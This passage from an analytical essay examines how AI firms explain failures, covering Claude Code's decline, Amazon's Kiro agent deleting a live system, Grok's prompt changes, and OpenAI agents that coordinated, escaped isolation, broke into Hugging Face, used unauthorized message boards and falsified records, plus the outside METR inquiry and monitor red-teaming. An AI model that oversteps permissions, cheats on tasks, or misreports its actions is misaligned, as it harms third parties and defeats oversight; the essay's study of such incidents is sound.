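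The audit comes from one demanding working environment and may not represent ordinary use, but it is far better evidence than most of what circulated that spring. VentureBeat describes a widely shared benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to fall from 83.3% to 68.3%. The first score was based on six tasks and the second on 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) offers another possible explanation, that people had got used to something that once felt magical and were noticing its flaws. That might explain a vague sense of decline, but it would not explain why the program opened files less often.

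Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thanked Laurenzo for her care but disputed her main conclusion. She had linked the decline to a February change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that this change affected only the display, and that what she saw was probably due to the lower effort setting and to adaptive thinking, a feature introduced on February 9 that lets the model decide how much to reason. He answered "This is false" to a more general accusation that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reports that he defended the effort change by saying the company had announced it in a pop-up and made it in response to feedback.

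InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that the symptoms in Laurenzo's audit closely match the three causes Anthropic identified, although Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims. For example, Laurenzo estimated that Claude's reasoning began getting shallower in February, but the earliest change in the postmortem dates from March 4.

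Adaptive thinking could be the missing cause, and Anthropic had evidence that it was. A user on the discussion site Hacker News gave Cherny examples of bad sessions. Cherny, posting as bcherny, found that they had all run at high effort, so the lower default effort couldn't be to blame. In the turns where Claude had made things up, it had done no reasoning. He wrote that the data pointed to adaptive thinking and that his team was investigating, and he suggested switching it off for now. The user did so and still got poor results.

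The April 23 report does not list adaptive thinking among the causes or explain why it was left out. The team may have investigated it and found nothing wrong, but readers can't tell whether engineers ruled it out or it was awkward to discuss. One sentence in the postmortem would have made this clear. This is the most specific omission outsiders have found in these reports, because the company's own product head had raised adaptive thinking in public.

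Anthropic was also slow to tell users what it had found. It fixed the caching bug on April 10. The next day Thariq Shihipar, of the Claude Code team, wrote that the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about Claude's decline. When Axios asked about the complaints for an article published on April 16, Anthropic referred it to a March 6 post about the effort setting. Users learned about the bug's role only on April 23. The engineers may have wanted to finish investigating first, and an early explanation could have been wrong. Rajesh Jethwa, a technology executive quoted in LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), credits the postmortem with specific commitments but thinks developers need to hear that a company is investigating even before it knows the cause.

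By then many customers no longer believed the company. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes users who felt "gaslit" and reports that some had cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI, whose rival tool Codex was gaining users, released a new model on the day the postmortem appeared. Such competition gives a company a reason to explain itself, since programmers can measure a decline and switch to a rival. Under the cost model, companies would be less open about failures that customers can't detect.

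### Speed, cost or scarce computers

Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made Claude reason less to save it. The company denied this, but its explanations varied. Nolan reports that Cherny first attributed the lower effort setting to complaints about token use. On April 23, Anthropic emphasized the long waits more. It first described the caching change as a way to reduce waiting too, then later in the same statement as a way to reduce users' costs. One Hacker News commenter, quoted by InfoQ, suspected that Anthropic wanted to cut its own costs and that latency was "a convenient excuse".

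These reasons are compatible, because a model that reasons less answers sooner, uses up a customer's allowance more slowly and costs Anthropic less to run. Anthropic's capacity was certainly under pressure. On March 26, the day it shipped the caching change, Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours and said this was to manage growing demand. VentureBeat reports that the company expected about 7% of users to hit limits they wouldn't have hit before. After the postmortem, Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure.

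Anthropic restored high effort while computing power was still scarce, and gave Opus 4.7 an even higher default. This counts against the suspicion that it had lowered effort mainly to save capacity, since it would have been giving up a lot of that capacity just to settle a dispute with customers. It may have looked for savings elsewhere, though. At about the same time, it tested removing Claude Code from its $20 plan for around 2% of new sign-ups.

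The most helpful documents would be those from before March 4 that show what savings engineers had projected and what reasons managers gave for approving the change, but Anthropic has published neither. In its postmortem, Anthropic admits that the trade-off was wrong and describes the benefits to users, but not the benefits to itself. This omission is an example of the third sign, a scope that leaves out incentives, though the account is otherwise frank about a product decision.

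The company's assurance that it never intentionally degrades its models is also problematic. Anthropic had knowingly chosen a default that made Claude Code slightly less intelligent, and customers pay for the whole product. Read narrowly, the assurance is consistent with the company's report, because the models themselves did not change.

### Tracing a habit to a reward

OpenAI traced a stranger failure to its cause in training. The company's recent models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In late April 2026, OpenAI explained in *Where the goblins came from* that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to answers with such metaphors while training a "Nerdy" personality that users could select.

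The Deep Feed (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. By GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's traffic but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common there as in the rest of the traffic. The word then spread to other personalities because OpenAI included some of the models' own answers in later training examples.

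This explanation goes deeper into training than the one for sycophancy. OpenAI identified a particular reward, measured its effect and tracked that effect from one model to the next. That weakens the general excuse that causes in training are too hard to find. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because counting mentions of goblins is easier than judging whether praise is excessive, which takes a person or another model.

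The cost model doesn't explain the goblin case well, because OpenAI investigated even though a repeat would have cost it very little. Argyris's theory explains it better. The mistake was harmless and funny, and the personality behind it was a minor feature, so nobody important had much to fear from what an investigation might find. Questioning the thumbs-up signal was more threatening, because it meant questioning how OpenAI judged whether ChatGPT was succeeding.

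In all these cases, outsiders could check only what they could see as users. Laurenzo had her own session files. InfoQ also describes a Reddit user who reported that Claude Code's system prompt still contained the instructions to keep answers short after Anthropic had announced their removal. That is one person's report, and Anthropic may have removed one instruction and kept others like it. But other users could check the prompt themselves, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can check how much a thumbs-up now counts in training.

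## When the cause itself is disputed: Amazon and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly accepted their users' account of what went wrong, and the argument was about what their postmortems left out. In the cases of Amazon and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, people dispute the cause itself. Both companies had products to protect. Amazon sells AI coding tools like those its own engineers were using when its systems failed, and Musk promotes xAI's chatbot, Grok, as politically neutral.

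### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes to a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes what four people told the Financial Times about the incident. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their cloud spending, for 13 hours in one of two AWS regions in mainland China.

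When the story came out in February 2026, Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. Amazon called the involvement of an AI tool "a coincidence", arguing that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

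The newspaper's sources added that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers involved had not needed the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", referring also to a second incident that involved Q Developer, another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told the technology news site GeekWire that the event had happened in a different part of Amazon.

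### Why both labels can be true

The Cost Explorer outage happened because an agent had permissions broad enough to delete a live system, it used them to do so, and no one was there to stop it. Changing any one of these would probably have prevented the outage. "User error" refers to the broad permissions and "agent error" to the deletion. Neither label covers the missing approval, which was the responsibility of whoever set the rules for changing live systems.

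Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake, but the best remedy depends on how often people and AI agents make such mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that engineers make 100,000 changes a year and 10% of them run with excessive permissions, which allow a mistaken deletion to cause an outage. If people try to delete something vital in one change out of 10,000, there will be one outage a year. If agents do so in one change out of 1,000, there will be ten. Halving the number of changes with excessive permissions would then prevent five outages, while making the agents as careful as people would prevent nine. Amazon made the relevant comparison when it said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders would need the error rates to check this.

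| Label | Likely next fix | What it means for sales |
|---|---|---|
| User error | Narrower permissions and more training | Kiro is safe to buy, and customers are responsible for setting it up properly. |
| Agent error | Tests for destructive actions, and limits on what Kiro may do by itself | Other customers' agents may make the same mistake, so Amazon has to change the product. |
| Missing approval | A second reviewer for every change to a live system | Customers may need the same rule, which would reduce the time Kiro saves them. |

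The first label best suits a company that sells Kiro by monthly subscription. In a statement to The Decoder about its own outage, AWS explained that users need to configure which actions Kiro can take. A convenient explanation can still be correct, but Amazon's engineers seem to have looked further than its press office did, since they introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Decoder thinks these measures fit poorly with the claim of user error. That seems too harsh, since a second reviewer is an ordinary protection against human mistakes.

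If a misconfigured role had been the whole problem, though, correcting it would have been enough. Amazon's remedies went further than its stated cause required, whereas the fourth sign of a narrowed investigation is usually that the remedies fall short. Amazon says no customer asked about the outage, so the cost model would also predict less effort. The company attributes the effort to its long-standing practice of reviewing incidents whatever their impact. Still, neither of these two remedies changes how Kiro decides what to delete.

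### The deleted line

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including an outage of nearly six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site, asked staff to attend a weekly meeting that is normally optional. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes the briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents". The note's list of contributing factors included "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards.

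The reference to AI-assisted changes was removed before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) credits the Financial Times, which had seen both versions, with discovering this, while *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) credits CNBC.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. That description is hard to accept because the engineer was acting on the AI tool's advice, though Amazon can reasonably consider the failure to contain the error the most important cause.

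The deleted line shows that somebody preparing a senior executive's briefing believed AI use had contributed to the outages, but not that they were right. The note listed AI as one factor among several, and people often correct drafts before a meeting. The deletion doesn't reveal a motive either. Whoever deleted the line may have found the claim inaccurate, worried about lawsuits, or wanted less in writing because the documents were reaching journalists. The engineers may still have discussed AI at length in the meeting. To judge the deletion, an investigator would need to know who made it, what reason they gave and what the participants then discussed.

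Amazon's reply doesn't refute the line either, because they cover different periods. According to Roytburg, the draft described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon's count of one incident covers outages "over the course of a week". AI-assisted changes could have contributed to several incidents since the previous summer but only one that week.

### What Amazon changed afterwards

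According to the briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, reports that Amazon denies requiring this. But the company did tighten its approvals. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers on these systems had to get two people to review each change, document it in an approval tool and use an automated system that enforces reliability rules.

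The reset seems to have applied whether or not an engineer had used AI. If so, Amazon's denial was accurate, though it gave readers little idea of how much had changed. Requiring senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes makes sense if AI tools are producing the errors. If the company's checks have become too weak in general, it makes sense to require two reviewers for every change.

The reported losses support the broader rule. NDTV says that Amazon's assistant Q was partly responsible for a March 2 outage in which the company lost 120,000 orders. On March 5, after a change that bypassed formal approval, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, about 98% of the total for the two outages. AI may have helped with the March 5 change, but an approval step could have caught it either way. The OECD database entry that attributes several outages to AI-assisted code probably overstates what anyone has established.

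None of this explains why the checks were too weak. Reviewers may have had too much code to check, since AI tools let engineers produce more of it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) reports that Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of staff to use Kiro every week and tracked adoption closely. There may also have been too few people left to check the code. Amazon had eliminated 16,000 corporate jobs in January. Several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, which Amazon disputes. If the engineers are right, this is close to the capability trap that Repenning and Sterman described, in which overworked staff give up the work that prevents failures.

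Amazon's two public replies mention neither the usage target nor the job cuts, so the third sign, a scope that omits incentives, applies at least to the public account. In November, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the company had revised its guidelines for engineers to emphasize results for customers over how much AI an engineer uses. This could remove a reason to use an agent where it doesn't help. But the change came eight months after the retail outages, and Amazon may have had other reasons for it.

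### Grok and the unauthorized change

On May 14, 2025, Grok began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, including one who had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and another who had asked about a baseball player's salary. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that somebody had bypassed the review process and changed Grok's system prompt to require a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to check such changes more strictly, publish its prompts and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

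These remedies fit the stated cause well, but xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, blamed an employee for an unapproved prompt change. Any changes xAI made after that did not prevent somebody from bypassing review three months later.

Both changes also pushed Grok towards positions that suited its owner, Musk, who had repeatedly promoted claims of white genocide. That doesn't show that he or any other manager ordered the changes. But investigators would have to ask whether the employees thought their boss would approve. xAI's explanation in May called the change unauthorized but did not identify the person responsible or give a motive.

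Changes to the prompt may not explain everything Grok did that spring. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when somebody asked for openness about other ways of steering the model.

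### Old instructions, new prompt

The July failure was worse. Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI gave a more detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces at length. According to xAI, an update to the software surrounding the model brought back obsolete instructions at about 11 p.m. on July 7 and was live for 16 hours.

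xAI's engineers used ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see which ones matter. They blamed three instructions: to speak bluntly without fear of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and stay engaging. In a thread full of hatred, these could lead Grok to echo it. xAI then deleted the old code and restructured the system.

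As a technical diagnosis, this is quite good, and a New York Times test supports its emphasis on the prompt. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions with the prompts xAI had used at different times. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, a business version without those prompts answered much more neutrally, at about the same level as ChatGPT and Gemini.

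But the same test shows that the company was deliberately moving Grok to the right. By July 11, its changes had shifted the answers to more than half the questions in that direction. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the July 4 weekend, before the old instructions returned, xAI had updated its public prompt to tell Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI removed this instruction after the antisemitic posts, then restored it on July 15.

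Restoring the permission wasn't necessarily reckless, since it required such claims to be well supported, and xAI had blamed the instructions to copy users' tone as well as the one about giving offence. Still, the company corrected the wording but kept the political aim, an example of what Argyris called single-loop learning. In its account, xAI did not explain why anyone had written the three instructions or why no test had exposed their effect before release. The monitoring team it promised in May should have helped, but xAI said it noticed the problem only on the morning of July 8, and the update stayed live until the afternoon.

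### Do the later failures fit?

Another failure in July 2025 did not fit the explanation that a bad instruction had slipped in. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial topic, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion. The Decoder notes that the official prompt contained no instruction to do this. According to xAI, quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said.

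That places the cause in the model's behaviour, yet xAI tried to fix it by adding lines to the prompt, including one requiring independent analysis. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of political bias in language models, reproduces a Grok 4 prompt with a similar patch, in which xAI told the model to reject any vulgar earlier posts by Grok that turned up in its searches. These patches resemble the fourth sign. A prompt edit was a sensible stopgap, but if the habit came from training, it could return in situations the new lines did not cover.

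For some failures in 2026, the only explanation came from the chatbot itself. In August, Grok falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination, then blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Prompt injection means slipping instructions into text that a model reads. That may have happened here, but a chatbot can also invent a plausible cause.

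Later that month, some users received paragraphs of gibberish from Grok. The Ukrainian-language *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Sizov, 2026) relays TechCrunch's report that xAI did not answer a request for comment. Grok's account on X called the problem a rare, temporary glitch and pointed out that the official status page showed every service working. This looks like the first sign, a service metric used in place of an explanation, although xAI's engineers may have investigated privately. The company was also short of experienced people because it had lost most of its founders and at least 50 researchers and engineers.

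Sexual images raise the question of management decisions more directly. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that such material was still available despite the company's promises. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state has since sued Musk, xAI and two related companies, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, the people in charge knew about the danger beforehand, and a faulty prompt would not explain why they did nothing.

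Outsiders often can't test xAI's explanations. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July and found that the newer model answered conservatives more often and gave different answers about abortion. The audit could not establish whether xAI intended these changes or they were a side effect of training. Nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison, because Grok 3 is no longer available to query.

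## Outside investigators admitted by consent: the 2026 agent incidents

Users can see a chatbot's answers, but not its training or the decisions behind its release. An outside investigator might see both if the company allows it. The best-documented attempts at such an investigation followed two incidents in July 2026, one at OpenAI and one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Both happened during testing, so no customers were waiting for a service to come back, and recovery meant making it safe to resume testing and training. The cases are useful because the terms of the investigations are on record, which is rare.

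How independent an outside inquiry is depends on who decides what the investigators may ask, see and publish, though people tend to call any outside inquiry independent.

### Seven questions and six days

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated during a test of hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible, according to an August letter from Representative Casar's office.

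OpenAI then asked METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do and how dangerous they could be, for an outside assessment. Two METR researchers did the work with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms, which the two sides agreed on July 29. The investigators had seven questions to answer:

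1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release any of them?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did different agents work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

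OpenAI also chose the start and end dates. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. Hugging Face's account and the investigators' analysis support the end date. The investigators couldn't check the start date because the terms did not let them look for earlier cases.

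The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back for two more days in early August, when they had questions about how it had compiled the data, and again in mid-August, after they pointed out that the data were incomplete. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. To check how complete the set was, they randomly sampled 100 of the agents' messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' main channel. This gave them some evidence of their own that the records were nearly complete, at least for that channel and those dates.

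The outside investigators could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves.

OpenAI could redact anything not already public, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also made changes to emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on the draft. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the report.

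METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. It published its 91-page report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page postmortem, according to Fortune (2026). The investigators had not seen the postmortem in advance, and the terms did not cover checking its claims.

### The causes they could not pursue

Under the agreement, the investigators did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or how OpenAI could correct it. Nor did they assess whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done anything worse, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were. This is a clear example of the third sign of a narrowed investigation, a scope that leaves out training and management decisions.

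Of the seven questions, only the one OpenAI added asked directly about a cause. It led to a real finding. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task has a reason to look for a way to cheat. A company can fix that cheaply by removing the impossible tasks. But the finding doesn't explain why agents that couldn't do their task went on to attack another company, even though they recognized this was outside their assignment.

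One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which could explain why they followed requests from one another. Wijk and colleagues mention this but could not pursue it because it was out of scope. They also note that OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

OpenAI disclosed some of what it had excluded from the investigation. At Black Hat, a security conference, it said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own infrastructure had continued after July 13. But the outside investigators couldn't examine either event. By September 9, other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. A letter from Senator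 Blumenthal's office (2026) describes the posts and reports the researchers' claim that OpenAI had apparently known about the site by June. It also cites an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. If these reports are right, OpenAI already had reason to suspect a broader pattern when it agreed to leave that question out of the investigation.

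The most direct evidence of business pressure concerns the months before the break-in. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on October 29 about two employees who had warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this from The New York Times, so their letter does not confirm it independently. If this is true, the release schedule contributed to the incident, though that doesn't show that it also narrowed the investigation. It does show a drawback of the investigation's terms, because investigators who are not allowed to assess safeguards are unlikely to ask why a company neglected them.

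### What METR had asked for the day before

METR published its own framework for such investigations on July 28, one day before the agreement. METR wants companies to track incidents and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the access METR thinks this requires.

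| Matter | METR's framework | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Investigators can run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. | They could run a model behind about 5% of the agents, but not the main one. |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts from the agreed period, most with small gaps |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
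| Training | Searches of the training data, and ideally experiments that remove parts of it | Out of scope |
| Remedies | A judgement on whether they would deal with the root causes | Out of scope |
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

Experiments that remove part of the training data are the most demanding item in the table. If a company suspects that certain exercises taught its agents to cheat, it can train a version of the model without those exercises and see whether the cheating stops. This could be very expensive for a large model. Searching the existing training records for similar incidents would cost far less and might show whether training had rewarded that behavior.

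The investigators answered most of METR's questions about what happened but very few about why. METR had allowed for this in the framework, on the grounds that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner. The August report could therefore be the first stage of a longer inquiry, if somebody carries out the rest.

Some later work covered ground that the terms had excluded. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. METR says they discovered several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI also announced that when it replayed the Hugging Face incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI knew what the monitors had to find. The three-week exercise was a harder test, since the attackers could try something new.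 Neither test would show which part of the training had made the agents behave as they did.

### Security, trade secrets and too much to read

Some of the limits had little to do with protecting OpenAI's business. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Two million tokens of ordinary English is about 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three investigators working ten-hour days for six days have 180 hours between them, not enough to read two transcripts of that length.

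The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two AI models involved in the attack, to read for them. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, such as missing a large amount of data in an early draft of a chart. It also tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Some of the agents had also falsified small parts of their own records. More time and money would have reduced these problems but not eliminated them.

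OpenAI had a good security reason to lock away a model that had just taken part in an attack on another company. But this also removed the most useful evidence, since nobody could put the model in a similar situation and see what it did. Engineers who roll back a faulty service face the same conflict. The model still exists in encrypted form, however, so OpenAI could let investigators test it later under strict isolation.

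The investigators' own data security matters too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a company could still reasonably insist that outside investigators work at its offices and take no data with them.

Trade secrets explain some of the terms better than others. Rivals could learn from a model's raw reasoning, which is a fair reason to paraphrase it in public. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to exclude training from the inquiry, because OpenAI had already trusted the investigators with more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and could have redacted what they wrote about training as well.

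None of these reasons accounts for excluding the remedies. Checking whether a repair plan fits the known causes doesn't require using a dangerous model or reading a million-token transcript. OpenAI may not have had a finished plan on July 29, when its own investigation was still underway, but it could have added that question before the last visit in mid-August. Someone suing OpenAI would want to know about the excluded subjects, especially the safeguards and the extent of the damage, so legal caution is a plausible explanation, though there is no direct evidence for it.

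### A favour or a precedent

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, criticized the inquiry's limited scope. In a letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) also wrote that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access did not amount to releasing the logs to the public. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams questioned the inquiry's independence because, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so only with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that could demand evidence.

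Senator Richard Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data for only a single week. The agreed period was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later, so his complaint about the data is largely right.

A less obvious problem is that METR would like companies to invite it back. Its investigators admit in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage other companies from calling in outsiders, and that this affected their judgement while they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Forensic firms that investigate data breaches have much the same problem with the lawyers who hire them. Refusing payment doesn't solve it for METR, because METR needs access from OpenAI. Readers can probably trust what the report states about the agents, but its tone towards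 OpenAI and its choice of what to emphasize are less reliable.

Wijk and colleagues nevertheless call the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, its researchers answered their questions frankly, and it supplied more data when they found gaps. It let them publish a long account of conduct that Blumenthal thinks could be a federal crime. After a data breach, lawyers for American companies often prevent any report from being written. Outsiders also doubted Amazon's and xAI's explanations, but those companies left them with only press statements and leaks to work from. OpenAI was unusually open by comparison, and the critics give it little credit for that.

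In October, OpenAI reportedly fired three safety researchers, which weakened the precedent. According to Constantin, the company checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators. OpenAI says the researchers violated its policies on sensitive information and that any safety warnings they had given played no part in the decision. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Whoever is right, employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell outside investigators, and some of the August report's best leads came from conversations with employees.

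On November 16 OpenAI announced a more formal arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as outside assessors of the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The announcement includes protocols for setting the scope, resolving disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Critics had attacked the August inquiry on these points, so OpenAI seems to have listened. The protocols will matter most when an assessor wants to examine or publish something OpenAI would prefer to leave out.

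### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress wanted answers to many of the questions that the August terms excluded. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) made the first request on July 31, asking OpenAI for a briefing partly because the company had apparently failed to detect the activity as it happened. On August 10, Casar and dozens of colleagues wrote to both OpenAI and Anthropic, which had reported its own incidents of agents breaking out of test environments to cheat on tasks.

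OpenAI answered on August 31 and referred Casar to its conference talk, a blog post, the METR report, and technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Casar called the answer insufficient. It left out how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, how the company had rated their risk before the test, and whether anyone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, as reports alleged. A company can thus use a narrow outside inquiry to answer much broader questions, even when the investigators have carefully explained its limits.

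Casar, a critic of the companies, was no more satisfied with Anthropic's answers. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), his office complains that Anthropic failed to answer most of the questions fully. One was how many times in the past year a model inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorized limits, and whether the company had told anyone. Casar gave both companies until September 15 to provide better answers. A count of incidents would reveal very little to an attacker, though a company might have good security reasons for withholding complete logs.

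Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had refused METR and Redwood anything, why it had given them data for such a short period, and when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches. He requested answers by September 24. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, sent 16 questions due by October 1. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, Hawley considered it reckless to keep testing after the company had detected problems. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and the tests continued both times, according to Casar's letter.

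OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply to either senator, though it may have answered privately. In their October letter, the 20 House Democrats complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the employees' warnings in its August reply. They also asked what the three fired researchers had shared and with whom, and asked for a reply by November 13.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). METR's president, Chris Painter, testified, and his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), covers the Hugging Face case, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. In Altman's absence, the senators heard about OpenAI's failure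 from the head of an organization that had seen only what OpenAI agreed to show it. Painter could describe the agents' behaviour in detail, but METR had not been able to judge the company's decisions.

The hearing produced more disagreement than action. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, while other senators worried that stricter rules would help China overtake the United States. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised the more basic problem that many agent incidents may never become public. Investigations that require a company's consent can't help with those, because a company that keeps an incident secret won't invite anyone to investigate it.

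### An institute investigates itself

Incidents also happen during evaluators' own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer while the UK AI Security Institute was testing the model's hacking skills. The model had internet access and was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. The Institute says no harm resulted.

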